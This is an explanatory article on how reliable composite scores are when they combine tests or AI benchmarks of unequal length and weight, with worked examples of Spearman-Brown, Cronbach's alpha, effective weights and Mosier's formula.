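# Reliability of composite scores built from tests and benchmarks of unequal length and weight

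## Scores, measurement error and reliability

A composite score is a weighted sum or average of scores on several components, such as tests, sections of an exam or benchmarks for AI models. Exam grades and rankings of AI systems are often based on composite scores. How much people can rely on a composite score depends partly on whether the same test-taker would get about the same score on different questions of the same kind.

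Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take to earn college credit, are a familiar example of composite scoring. In English Literature, 55 multiple-choice questions carry 45% of the score and three written answers carry the other 55% (College Board, *AP English Literature and Composition Exam*). One written answer therefore counts for about 18% of the score, some 22 times as much as one multiple-choice question. The College Board converts the composite into a grade from 1 to 5, and many US colleges give credit, or let students skip the equivalent course, for a 3 or higher (College Board, *About AP Scores*). Test developers can fix the weights in advance, or psychometricians can set them after the scoring, according to Powers and Brennan's (2009) study of the AP exams in Biology and World History.

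The company Artificial Analysis builds its index of AI capability in the same way, from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for the November 2026 version of the index. One has 40 physics problems and a 10% weight, while another has 3,000 knowledge questions and a 15% weight. The technology news site VentureBeat describes benchmark scores as a tool for enterprises deciding which AI system to deploy.

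A student just below the cut for a 3, or a company choosing between two models that score a point apart, has reason to ask how much of the gap is luck. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as how consistent scores are across occasions, editions of the test and raters. Classical test theory is the standard way to quantify it.

### True score and error

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace the theory to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work of 1904. It starts from one equation:

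observed score = true score + error, or *X* = *T* + *E*

Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, explain the terms by imagining an eighth-grade student who takes the same mathematics test 100 times without learning from it, remembering it or getting tired. The scores still vary, because the student guesses, misreads a question or has a bad morning. In their made-up data the scores average 19.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The average is the student's true score. The standard deviation is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one sitting.

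The word "true" is unfortunate here, because a true score is only the average over endless equivalent testings. Traub and Rowley give the example of a student whose well-developed test-taking skills make every score overstate what the student knows. This overstatement is a bias that raises the student's true score. Only the scatter around the true score counts as error.

The theory needs a few assumptions. Errors average out to zero for each test-taker over many testings. Across a population of test-takers, errors have no correlation with true scores, so strong students are not systematically luckier than weak ones. And the errors on one version of the test have no correlation with the errors on another. It follows that variances add up (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

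variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Lewis, in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the error is equally large at every level of ability. Lewis concedes that this certainly does not hold outside simulated data, but defends it because the resulting formulas are useful in many settings.

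### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences between test-takers' scores are random error, to 1, where none are. A list of scores looks much the same whether its reliability is high or low. Traub and Rowley point out that an observed variance of 100 might consist of 90 parts true variance and 10 parts error, or of 40 parts true variance and 60 parts error.

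Nobody can observe a true score, so testers estimate reliability indirectly. If two versions of a test are parallel, meaning that every test-taker has the same true score on both and the errors are equally large, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability. Traub and Rowley illustrate this with 199 eighth-graders who took two 30-question mathematics tests built to be interchangeable. Most students scored similarly on both, but one went from 27 to 16 and another from 5 to 16. The correlation was 0.63. The same students' scores on two vocabulary tests had a correlation of 0.86. One vocabulary test was about two points harder than the other, but a difference that shifts every score equally does not affect the correlation.

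A reliability of 0.86 says little about how far one person's score may be off. For that, testers convert it into score points:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

*Classical Test Theory*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84. The standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points, so an approximate 95% interval for someone who scores 70 runs from 62 to 78. That is wide for a test whose reliability sounds respectable, and a pass mark could easily fall inside it. The standard error is also an average over test-takers. Lee and Harris report that the error usually differs along the score scale, and they think the field has paid too little attention to this.

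### What happens when a test gets longer

Any test is a sample of the questions its makers might have asked, and in a small sample the luck of the draw matters more. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of a test after a change in length:

new reliability = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the present reliability and *n* is the new length divided by the old. If a 40-question test has a reliability of 0.70 and is lengthened to 80 comparable questions, *n* is 2 and the new reliability is 1.40 ÷ 1.70, or about 0.82.

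A longer test is more reliable because adding parts increases the true differences between students faster than it increases error. If a test is doubled in length, a student who knows more than a classmate has that advantage in both halves, so the true gap between them doubles. Errors partly cancel, since a lucky guess in one half may be offset by a careless slip in the other. In Lewis's derivation, a test made of *k* parallel parts has *k*² times the true-score variance of one part but only *k* times the error variance, so the standard deviation of true scores grows by a factor of *k* and that of error by √*k*.

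Suppose the scores on the 40-question test have a standard deviation of 5 points. Their variance is 25, of which 17.5 is true variance and 7.5 is error. The rest follows:

| Questions | SD of true scores (points) | Standard error (points) | Standard error (% of questions) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 0.82 |
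| 160 | 16.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.90 |

As a test gets longer, the measurement error grows in points but shrinks as a percentage of the questions, which is the scale on which most people read a score. The gains in reliability also taper off. Going from 20 questions to 40 adds 0.16 to the reliability, while going from 80 to 160 requires four times as many new questions and adds half as much.

All of this assumes that the new questions are of the same type as the old ones and test similar knowledge, and that test-takers approach them in the same way. Traub and Rowley predict that doubling a 30-question test would raise its reliability from 0.72 to 0.84, and that doubling it again would raise it to 0.91. They call the second prediction exceedingly risky, because boredom and fatigue may change how students answer a 120-question test.

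Essay sections tend to be less reliable than multiple-choice sections that take the same time, partly because they have fewer questions. Three essays cover few topics, so a student's score depends heavily on luck with those topics. Inconsistent marking adds further error.

### Reliability depends on who takes the test

A test's reliability depends on who takes it, because reliability is a ratio and one of its terms is how widely the test-takers vary. Lee and Harris note that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, while the standard error of measurement is relatively insensitive to it.

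If a test's standard error of measurement is 1.5 points, its error variance is 2.25. In a mixed group whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 1 − 2.25/100, or about 0.98. If a selected group whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 2 takes the same test, reliability is 1 − 2.25/4, or about 0.44. Each score is as precise as before, but the people in the selected group are so close together that an error of 1.5 points is enough to change their order.

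Traub and Rowley give the example of a teacher who improves every year. As more students score near the top of the end-of-course test, the spread of scores shrinks and the test becomes less reliable. AI benchmarks have had the same problem. In its coverage of version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, released in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the traditional tests could no longer distinguish the leading models because the models had become too good. The new version used harder benchmarks, on which the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 before.

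A reliability figure means little without a description of the group it was calculated from. Lewis warns against calculating a standard error from one population's reliability and another's standard deviation. An index with a reliability of 0.98 across AI models from the weakest to the best may still rank the top five poorly, which is usually the comparison buyers care about.

### Cronbach's alpha

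Giving everybody two full versions of a test doubles the testing time, so testers mostly estimate reliability from a single sitting. Their usual tool is coefficient alpha, or Cronbach's alpha, after the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who published it under that name in 1951. The idea is to treat each question as a miniature test and to look at how far the questions vary together. For a test of *k* questions:

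alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions ÷ variance of the total score)

If the questions had nothing in common, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the question variances, and alpha would be 0. When the same people tend to do well across the questions, the total varies much more than that, and alpha rises. In the 40-question example, the total has a variance of 25. If the question variances add up to 7.94, alpha is 40/39 × (1 − 7.94/25), or 0.70.

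Alpha equals reliability when the test-takers' true scores on any two questions differ only by a constant. Otherwise, Lewis states, it is a lower bound on reliability, provided that the errors on different questions are independent. Lee and Harris think the phrase "lower bound", which testers like to quote as a sign that alpha is cautious, is potentially misleading. A single sitting contains no information about how scores would change on another day, so anyone who wants to generalise across days will probably get too high a figure from alpha. They also reject the common use of alpha as proof that all the questions measure one thing, because its derivation does not require that. Cronbach himself wrote in 2004 that he no longer considered alpha the best formula for most data. For a composite of unlike sections, ordinary alpha tends to be too low because it counts real differences between a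 person's abilities as error.

### Reliability is not validity

Validity concerns whether a score supports how people interpret and use it. A mathematics test in convoluted English may rank students very consistently while partly measuring how well they read. Reading skill is part of their true scores, so no reliability coefficient will reveal the problem, and adding more questions of the same kind will only measure the same mix of skills more precisely. Pursuing reliability for its own sake can even reduce validity. An English exam with no essays would probably be more reliable per hour of testing, but it would not show whether a student can build an argument about a poem.

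### AI models as test-takers

The theory also applies to AI, with models as the test-takers, benchmarks as the components, and the set of models the index-maker has decided to compare as the population. Repeated testing is easier with models than with students. Traub and Rowley had to imagine a student who could retake a test without remembering it, whereas an evaluator can run the same model on the same benchmark as often as the budget allows, and the model retains nothing from earlier runs.

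A model's score varies between runs because evaluators usually have it choose each word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. The same model may therefore solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and the resulting variation in its score is called rerun error. Question-sampling error arises because a benchmark includes only some of the possible questions of its kind, and others might have suited the model better or worse.

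Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of problems. In an invented example with 40 problems, model A always solves 20 and never solves the other 20, while model B has an even chance of solving each problem on every run. Both have an expected score of 50%. A scores exactly 50% every time, while B's score has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Averaging five runs, as Artificial Analysis does for its 40 physics problems, reduces B's standard deviation to 3.5 points but makes no difference for A. If A can solve half of all problems of this kind, its score would also have a standard deviation of about 8 points across different sets of 40, and only more problems would reduce that. Real models fall somewhere between A and B.

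When all the models answer the same questions, part of the question-sampling error cancels out of the comparison. A hard set of questions lowers every score without necessarily changing the ranking, but a set that happens to favour one model over another distorts it. Generalizability theory, which extends classical test theory by estimating several sources of error separately, therefore distinguishes absolute error, in the score itself, from relative error, in a test-taker's standing among the others.

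Which error matters depends on the claim. Lee and Harris insist that no definition of a replication is universally correct, and that investigators have to choose one to fit how they will use the scores. An investigator can ignore question-sampling error if they only want to know what a model would score on these 40 problems next week, but not if they claim that one model is better at physics than another. A close match between two runs on the same problems is no evidence for that broader claim.

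## How much each component really counts

A composite's published weights may be a poor guide to how much each component affects the result. In *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) repeat the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's old observation that weighting is unavoidable, because anyone who adds scores together weights them, even without specifying weights.

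People use "weight" for several quantities. The nominal weight is the number the builder multiplies a component's score by before adding the scores together. The relative weight is the component's share of the composite's possible points, such as the 45% for multiple choice in AP English Literature. The effective weight is the share of the composite's variance that the component accounts for in a given group of test-takers.

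### Length as a hidden weight

Adding up the raw points is the simplest way to combine components, and it makes the longest component count most. Childs and colleagues studied a ninth-grade mathematics test in Ontario on which long written answers supplied 96 of the 141 points, or 68%. The testing programme wanted them to supply 60%, so it multiplied their scores by 0.88 and raised the weights of the other questions.

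Benchmarks for AI models differ much more in length. If an index-maker pools the questions of a 3,000-question benchmark and a 40-question benchmark, a model that goes from solving none of the 40 problems to solving all of them gains about 1.3 percentage points (40 of 3,040). If the index-maker averages the two percentages instead, the same improvement is worth 50 points, and each question in the short benchmark counts 75 times as much as one in the long benchmark. The index-maker therefore has to decide whether to weight all questions equally, by pooling, or all benchmarks equally, by averaging.

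Longer components also count for more within a single benchmark. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the MMLU data analysed in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the "miscellaneous" category has 783 questions and abstract algebra has 100, so a pooled score gives the miscellaneous questions nearly eight times the weight of algebra. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports that pruning over-represented subdomains changed overall scores substantially on benchmarks where models did much better in some subdomains than in others, and left scores comparatively stable elsewhere.

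### Spread, saturation and effective weight

Averaging percentages stops a component's length from determining its weight, but how much the component counts also depends on how widely scores on it vary. If every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the benchmark adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking, whatever its nominal weight. *skLEP* (2025), which introduces a set of Slovak language tasks, criticises simple averages for assuming that the same point difference matters equally on every task.

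The effective weight takes the spread into account:

effective weight = *w* × Cov(component, composite) ÷ Var(composite)

Here *w* is the nominal weight and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two scores vary together. The covariance equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The components' effective weights add up to 1.

Suppose an index averages two benchmarks, so that each has a nominal weight of ½, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6 across the models. On a hard benchmark the standard deviation is 20 points. On an easy one, where most models are close to the maximum, it is 2 points. The calculation runs as follows:

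- The covariance of the two benchmarks is 0.6 × 20 × 2 = 24.
- The variance of the composite is ¼ × 400 + ¼ × 4 + 2 × ¼ × 24 = 113.
- The covariance of the hard benchmark with the composite is ½ × 400 + ½ × 24 = 212, so its effective weight is ½ × 212 ÷ 113, or about 94%.
- The covariance of the easy benchmark with the composite is ½ × 4 + ½ × 24 = 14, so its effective weight is about 6%.

Even that 6% comes mostly from the easy benchmark's overlap with the hard one. Its own variance contributes less than 1% of the composite's.

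A benchmark is saturated when many models score near the maximum, and saturation reduces its effective weight. If the easy benchmark once had a standard deviation of 20 points too, it accounted for half of the composite's variance. With the correlation and the index-maker's formula unchanged, its share falls to 30% when its standard deviation drops to 10, to 16% at 5 and to 6% at 2. A benchmark so hard that every model scores near zero also has little effective weight.

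The nominal weights still determine how much a gain on each benchmark raises the composite. In this example, one more point on either benchmark raises it by half a point, so a developer can trade a point on one for a point on the other. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the ratio of two nominal weights as this rate of exchange. The ratio does not show which benchmark is responsible for the differences between models. That depends on the effective weights, which, like reliability, change with the set of models.

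### Standardising and rescaling

Standardising each component before averaging (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) removes differences in spread. Chang (2009), in *Choice of Weighting Scheme in Forming the Composite*, tried this on 5,000 students' results from Taiwan's five-subject Basic Competence Test. The official composite gave every subject a nominal weight of 20%, but English had an effective weight of 25.4% because its scores varied most, and natural science had 16.3% because its scores varied least. Dividing each score by its standard deviation brought all five effective weights to between 19.5% and 20.4%.

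Another common method is to rescale each component to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest. This equalises the ranges but not the standard deviations, and it makes the weights depend on the most extreme test-takers. If one weak model scores 10% on a benchmark and all the others score between 90% and 95%, rescaling puts the others between 0.94 and 1. The benchmark then separates the weak model from the rest but adds little to the differences among the others.

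The choice of method can change which component dominates. In the following example, the hard benchmark has 40 questions, with scores ranging from 10% to 80%, and the easy one has 3,000, with scores ranging from 88% to 96%. The standard deviations and correlation are the same as in the earlier example.

| Method | Effective weight of the short, hard benchmark | Effective weight of the long, easy benchmark |
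|---|---|---|
| Add raw points | 8% | 92% |
| Average the percentages | 94% | 6% |
| Standardise, then average | 50% | 50% |
| Rescale to 0–1, then average | 54% | 46% |

Standardising two components and averaging them always gives each an effective weight of half. With three or more, the effective weights depend on the correlations between components. Chang's result was so even because the correlations between subjects all lay between 0.79 and 0.88. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, standardises all three and weights them equally. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the effective weights are 39% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications. An index that includes two near-duplicate benchmarks is tilted towards them in the same way.

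To correct this, the dean has to decide what "counting equally" means. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for weights that make the composite correlate equally with every component. For the dean, these weights are 1 for publications and 0.59 for each of the other two components, but publications would then have an effective weight of 46%. To give each component an effective weight of one third, the dean would need weights of 1 for publications and 0.77 for each of the others.

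Paruolo and colleagues also prefer a measure based on correlation, because an effective weight can be negative when a component correlates negatively with the rest, and a negative share of variance is hard to interpret. Their measure is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite. In the Sustainable Society Index, a ranking of 151 countries, two components each had a nominal weight of 2/7. Holding one fixed would cut the variance by 67%, and holding the other fixed would cut it by 9%. Negative correlations between the components caused the gap.

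Their measure has an oddity too, because a component can score on it just by correlating with other components. A benchmark with a nominal weight of zero would still score 0.36 if its correlation with the composite were 0.6. The effective weight is a better guide to how a formula uses its components, and a negative value is a useful sign that the components offset each other.

Standardising also has practical drawbacks. It uses the means and standard deviations of a particular set of test-takers, so adding a few new models to an index changes the scores of all the old ones. Paruolo and colleagues note that this makes it harder to compare scores between years, and that standardising may work poorly when a few scores are extreme. An index-maker can avoid the first problem by fixing the means and standard deviations at the start, but the effective weights will then drift again as models improve.

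Other kinds of average also create hidden weights. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to make software run faster. Its overall score is a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1 ÷ speedup, so a task with a speedup of 0.01 adds 100 times as much to the sum as a task with a speedup of 1. The ten worst tasks, 2% of the total, contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the submission. The paper accepts that penalizing bad failures is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether an agent was worse in general or failed badly on a few tasks.

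### Weight in true scores and weight in error

Part of a composite's variance is measurement error, and a component's share of that error can be very different from its share of the true differences. In *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2016) works through an example that resembles a real exam, with 100 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and four written questions worth up to ten points each. The builder wants a 150-point composite in which multiple choice supplies 60% of the points, so the nominal weights are 0.9 for multiple choice and 1.5 for the written section.

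| | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Relative weight (share of points) | 60% | 40% |
| Effective weight in true-score variance | 58% | 42% |
| Effective weight in error variance | 32% | 68% |

The written section has the larger nominal weight but the smaller share of the points, which is one reason to ask what people mean by a section's "weight." Its share of the true-score variance is close to its share of the points, but it contributes more than twice as much error variance as the multiple-choice section. To express error in composite points, Brennan multiplies each section's error variance by the square of its nominal weight, which is 0.81 for multiple choice and 2.25 for the written section. Errors in different sections are uncorrelated in this model, so no covariance evens out the shares. The written section contributes 68% of the error variance,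 but error is only about 6.5% of the composite's total variance in this exam.

The gap can be much wider, especially when a builder standardises a saturated benchmark. Suppose the standard error of measurement in the earlier example is 1.5 points on the easy benchmark and 3 points on the hard one. If the builder averages the percentages, the easy benchmark accounts for 6% of the true-score variance and 20% of the error variance. Standardising raises those shares to 40% and 96%, because it stretches the small differences between models on the easy benchmark, and more than half of the variance in those differences is error. According to Chang, Gulliksen advised against routinely dividing by the standard deviation, partly because the standard deviation reflects both true differences and error.

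### Implicit weights in item response models

Some testing programmes and AI evaluators estimate ability with a statistical model instead of adding points. In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability, *θ*, and on properties of the question. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question only a difficulty, *b*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

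The two-parameter model adds the question's discrimination, *a*, and replaces *θ* − *b* with *a*(*θ* − *b*). A question discriminates well if the chance of a correct answer rises steeply with ability. If strong and weak test-takers do equally well on a question, its discrimination is zero.

Neither model has weights in its formula, but both imply them. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Test-takers who answer the same questions and get the same number right therefore receive the same estimate, so every question has equal weight. Takayama and Shimizu derive the corresponding condition for the two-parameter model, in which each answer is multiplied by the question's discrimination:

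sum of *a* × actual score = sum of *a* × expected score

If three questions are weighted by their discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5, a model that solves only the first scores 2. A model that solves only the other two scores 1.5 and ranks lower, despite having more correct answers. The weighted total does not depend on difficulty, so when every model answers the same questions, solving a hard one adds no more than solving an easy one with the same discrimination.

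Childs and colleagues cite Frederic Lord's 1980 demonstration that these weights are optimal for questions marked right or wrong, meaning that they maximize precision if the model describes the data correctly. There is some evidence that they also help in practice. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Giving such questions little weight reduces the effect of those errors. The resulting ability estimates also predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark better than plain accuracy did.

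Questions within a benchmark can carry very unequal weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports roughly tenfold differences in discrimination between questions within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model, which weights questions equally, on all eight. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU (45%), so those questions had no influence on the ability estimates.

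Discrimination is also hard to estimate, and it may not carry over to a new setting. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares discrimination estimates for the same mathematics problems in different languages. The average correlation between two languages was 0.10, so a problem that counted heavily in one could count for little in another. The paper attributes this to the wording of the problems in each language. Noisy estimates would also lower the correlations, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that tens or hundreds of AI models are few compared with the samples available in human testing. Either way, discriminations estimated in one language may be close to arbitrary as weights in another.

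## Calculating the reliability of a weighted composite

*On the reliability of a weighted composite* (Mosier, 1943) gives a formula for calculating the reliability of a composite score using only its components' weights, reliabilities, standard deviations and correlations. Someone building a composite can use the same formula to calculate how different weights would change its reliability. Mosier also derived the weights that maximize reliability, though these may not suit the score's purpose.

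### The general formula

A composite consists of a weighted sum of true scores and a weighted sum of errors. The formula comes from working out how much of the composite's variance is error:

1. A component's error variance is its variance × (1 − its reliability).
2. Multiplying a component's scores by a weight *w* multiplies their error variance by *w*².
3. If the errors on different components are uncorrelated, the composite's error variance is the sum of these weighted error variances.
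4. Dividing that sum by the composite's variance gives the share that is error, and the rest is the reliability.

In one line, with Σ standing for a sum over all the components:

composite reliability = 1 − Σ (*w*² × component variance × (1 − component reliability)) ÷ composite variance

The composite's variance can come straight from the test-takers' composite scores. A builder who has only the components' standard deviations (*s*) and correlation (*r*) can calculate it. For two components, A and B:

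composite variance = (*w*A × *s*A)² + (*w*B × *s*B)² + 2 × *r* × (*w*A × *s*A) × (*w*B × *s*B)

With more components, every further pair adds a term like the last one.

The correlations affect only the composite's variance. If errors are uncorrelated, any covariance between components must come from true scores, so positive correlations add true variance without adding error variance. A composite can therefore be more reliable than any of its parts. *Composite Scores*, a chapter of the online textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, gives an example of three components with reliabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76 and correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. Their unweighted sum has a reliability of 0.92. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, which favour the least reliable component, the reliability drops to 0.88.

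Negative correlations between components lower the composite's reliability. Suppose two equally weighted components have the same standard deviation and a reliability of 0.80 each. The composite's reliability is 0.87 if their correlation is 0.5, 0.80 if it is zero and 0.60 if it is −0.5. When the correlation is negative, the true differences partly cancel while the errors still add up. The common rule of thumb that a composite of two components is at least as reliable as the worse of them holds only when the weights are positive and the correlation is not negative.

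### Special cases

Several better-known formulas are versions of Mosier's with extra assumptions. If the builder standardises every component first, all the variances equal 1 and drop out. What remains is the formula that Wang and Stanley published in 1970:

composite reliability = 1 − Σ (*w*² × (1 − component reliability)) ÷ composite variance

Stratified alpha is the case in which every weight is 1 and Cronbach's alpha supplies the reliability of each component:

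stratified alpha = 1 − Σ (component variance × (1 − component alpha)) ÷ variance of the total

Stratified alpha can still be used with unequal weights if each component score is first multiplied by its weight. *Stratified Cronbach's Alpha*, a free R function, calculates it from the scores on individual questions and a list assigning each question to a component.

Mosier's formula reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula when the composite is the sum of *n* parallel tests, each with a reliability of *r*, which is also the correlation between any two of them. If each test has a variance of 1, the sum has an error variance of *n* × (1 − *r*) and a total variance of *n* + *n* × (*n* − 1) × *r*. Mosier's formula then gives 1 − (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), which simplifies to Spearman-Brown.

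### A worked example

Qingping He (2009), in *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*, tried several methods on one set of simulated data for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. The data cover 2,000 test-takers and two tests of slightly different abilities:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 30 |
| Maximum score | 40 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 5.58 | 10.40 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.83 | 0.91 |

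The correlation between the two scores is 0.77. The procedure is to estimate each component's reliability and variance and the correlations between components, choose the weights, apply the formula, and convert the result into a standard error of measurement.

If the builder simply adds the two scores, both weights are 1:

- Test 1 has a variance of 5.58² = 31.14, of which 31.14 × 0.17 = 5.29 is error.
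- Test 2 has a variance of 10.40² = 108.16, of which 108.16 × 0.09 = 9.73 is error.
- The covariance is 0.77 × 5.58 × 10.40 = 44.68.
- The composite's variance is 31.14 + 108.16 + 2 × 44.68 = 228.67.
- Its reliability is 1 − (5.29 + 9.73) ÷ 228.67 = 0.93.
- Its standard error is √15.03, or 3.9 points out of 100.

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same reliability, since only the ratio between the weights matters. With a weight of 0.9 on Test 1 and 0.1 on Test 2, the calculation changes as follows:

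- The error variance is 0.81 × 5.29 + 0.01 × 9.73 = 4.38.
- The composite's variance is 0.81 × 31.14 + 0.01 × 108.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 44.68 = 34.35.
- Its reliability is 1 − 4.38 ÷ 34.35 = 0.87.
- Its standard error is √4.38, or 2.1 points out of 42.

The standard error is smaller in points but larger as a share of the maximum score, at 5.0% compared with 3.9%. This composite consists almost entirely of Test 1, the less reliable test, but the small contribution from Test 2 still raises the composite's reliability above Test 1's 0.83.

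In the plain sum, Test 2 has an effective weight of 67% because its scores vary more. Standardising both tests first makes them count equally, and the reliability is still 0.93.

The first step, estimating the component reliabilities, needs care. Alpha does not cover changes from day to day, and for an essay paper with one marker it does not cover disagreement between markers either. Lee and Harris note that investigators often prefer the correlation between two editions taken on different days, because it reflects both the choice of questions and the occasion. If a builder uses that correlation for one component and alpha for another, the composite's reliability figure covers day-to-day error in only part of the exam.

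### Changing length and weight together

The same calculation can show whether lengthening a component is worthwhile. Suppose the builder doubles Test 1 to 80 comparable questions but rescales it to keep it worth 40 points. By the Spearman-Brown formula, its reliability rises from 0.83 to 0.91. The true variance stays at 25.84 and the error variance halves to 2.65, so the test's total variance falls to 28.49. The covariance with Test 2 does not change. In the plain sum, the composite's reliability becomes 1 − (2.65 + 9.73) ÷ 226.02, or 0.945.

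| | Equal weights | 0.9 on Test 1, 0.1 on Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original lengths | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| Test 1 doubled to 80 questions | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Test 2 doubled to 60 questions | 0.955 | 0.874 |

With equal weights, lengthening Test 2 raises the composite's reliability more than lengthening Test 1 does, even though Test 2 is already more reliable and gains only 30 questions, compared with 40 for Test 1. Test 2 is on a larger scale and contributes 65% of the composite's error variance. When Test 2 has a weight of only 0.1, doubling its length barely improves the composite's reliability.

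In general, making a component *n* times as long removes this much error variance from the composite:

*w*² × component variance × (1 − component reliability) × (1 − 1/*n*)

Low reliability is therefore a poor guide to which components need new questions, unless the builder also considers each component's weight and spread.

If the builder doubles Test 1 and adds up the raw points without rescaling, Test 1 is worth 80 points and its effective weight rises from 33% to 51%. The reliability rises to 0.949, but the composite measures a different mix of abilities.

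### Common mistakes

Calculating alpha from the component scores alone, with each component treated as a question, can underestimate the reliability of the composite. For the plain sum of He's two tests, this gives 0.78 instead of 0.93. The error is much larger for three standardised components that each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.30 with each other. Alpha over these components is 0.56, while the reliability of their sum is 0.94. Most of the gap consists of real differences in what people are good at, which alpha counts as error. A low alpha across a set of AI safety benchmarks may likewise mean only that the benchmarks measure different things.

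Pooling all the questions into a single alpha is a milder version of this mistake. *A note on using stratified alpha to estimate the composite reliability* (Rae, 2007) shows that stratified alpha equals the true reliability if errors are uncorrelated and the true scores on any two questions within a component differ only by a constant. For ordinary alpha to equal the true reliability, the second condition must hold across the whole test, which is unlikely when the components measure different abilities.

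The difference between ordinary and stratified alpha is often small in practice. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, split a real multiple-choice exam into two matched forms, each with sections of 13, 12 and 6 questions, and analysed the results of 3,000 people. On one form, ordinary alpha was 0.730 and stratified alpha was 0.735. The correlation between the forms, the benchmark, was 0.732. Ordinary alpha is less accurate when an exam has many short sections with little in common. If five sections have four questions each, with correlations of 0.5 between questions in the same section and zero between sections, ordinary alpha is 0.63 and stratified alpha is 0.80. Rae recommends reporting both.

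Pooling the questions also leaves out the component weights, so the resulting alpha describes the raw total. For a weighted composite, the builder has to multiply each question's score by its component's weight before calculating alpha.

Correlated errors have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If a student has a fever on the day of the exam, it lowers their score on every section. The formula assumes that all covariance between components is true variance, so it counts the effect of the fever as a real difference between students. In the plain sum of Test 1 and Test 2, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors would lower the reliability from 0.934 to 0.915 and raise the standard error from 3.9 points to 4.4. Sections can share other sources of error, such as a marker or a reading passage. In an AI index, one AI judge might score several benchmarks and favour the same model's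 style on all of them.

Rae proves that positively correlated errors make stratified alpha too high under conditions where it would otherwise be exact. ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford University, gives a form of Mosier's formula that allows for these correlations, but whoever builds the composite would need to estimate them. One way is to give the components on different days, or have different people mark them, and measure how much their covariance falls.

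The inputs should also come from the people whose scores the builder wants to compare. For example, ROAR's composite has a reliability of 0.91 across children from kindergarten to second grade, but 0.87 to 0.89 within each grade.

A handful of test-takers is too few to estimate reliability precisely. Suppose the error variance of the plain sum is known to be 15.03, and its total variance is estimated as 228.67 from ten people whose scores follow a normal distribution. The estimated reliability is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.98. With 2,000 people, the interval would be about 0.930 to 0.938. Estimating the error variance from the same ten people would make the ten-person interval even wider.

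In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found the same imbalance in a study of 42 AI systems. The uncertainty in the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate, while the smallest difference the tests could detect was known to within about 7%. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result. For an index of a few dozen models, the standard error is similarly a firmer basis for judgement than the reliability coefficient.

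### Several sources of error at once

Mosier's formula has one error term for each component, whereas generalizability theory separates the error by source, so an investigator can see whether to add questions, markers or testing days. The investigator first runs a study that varies the possible sources of error, called facets, and estimates how much variance comes from each. The investigator then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

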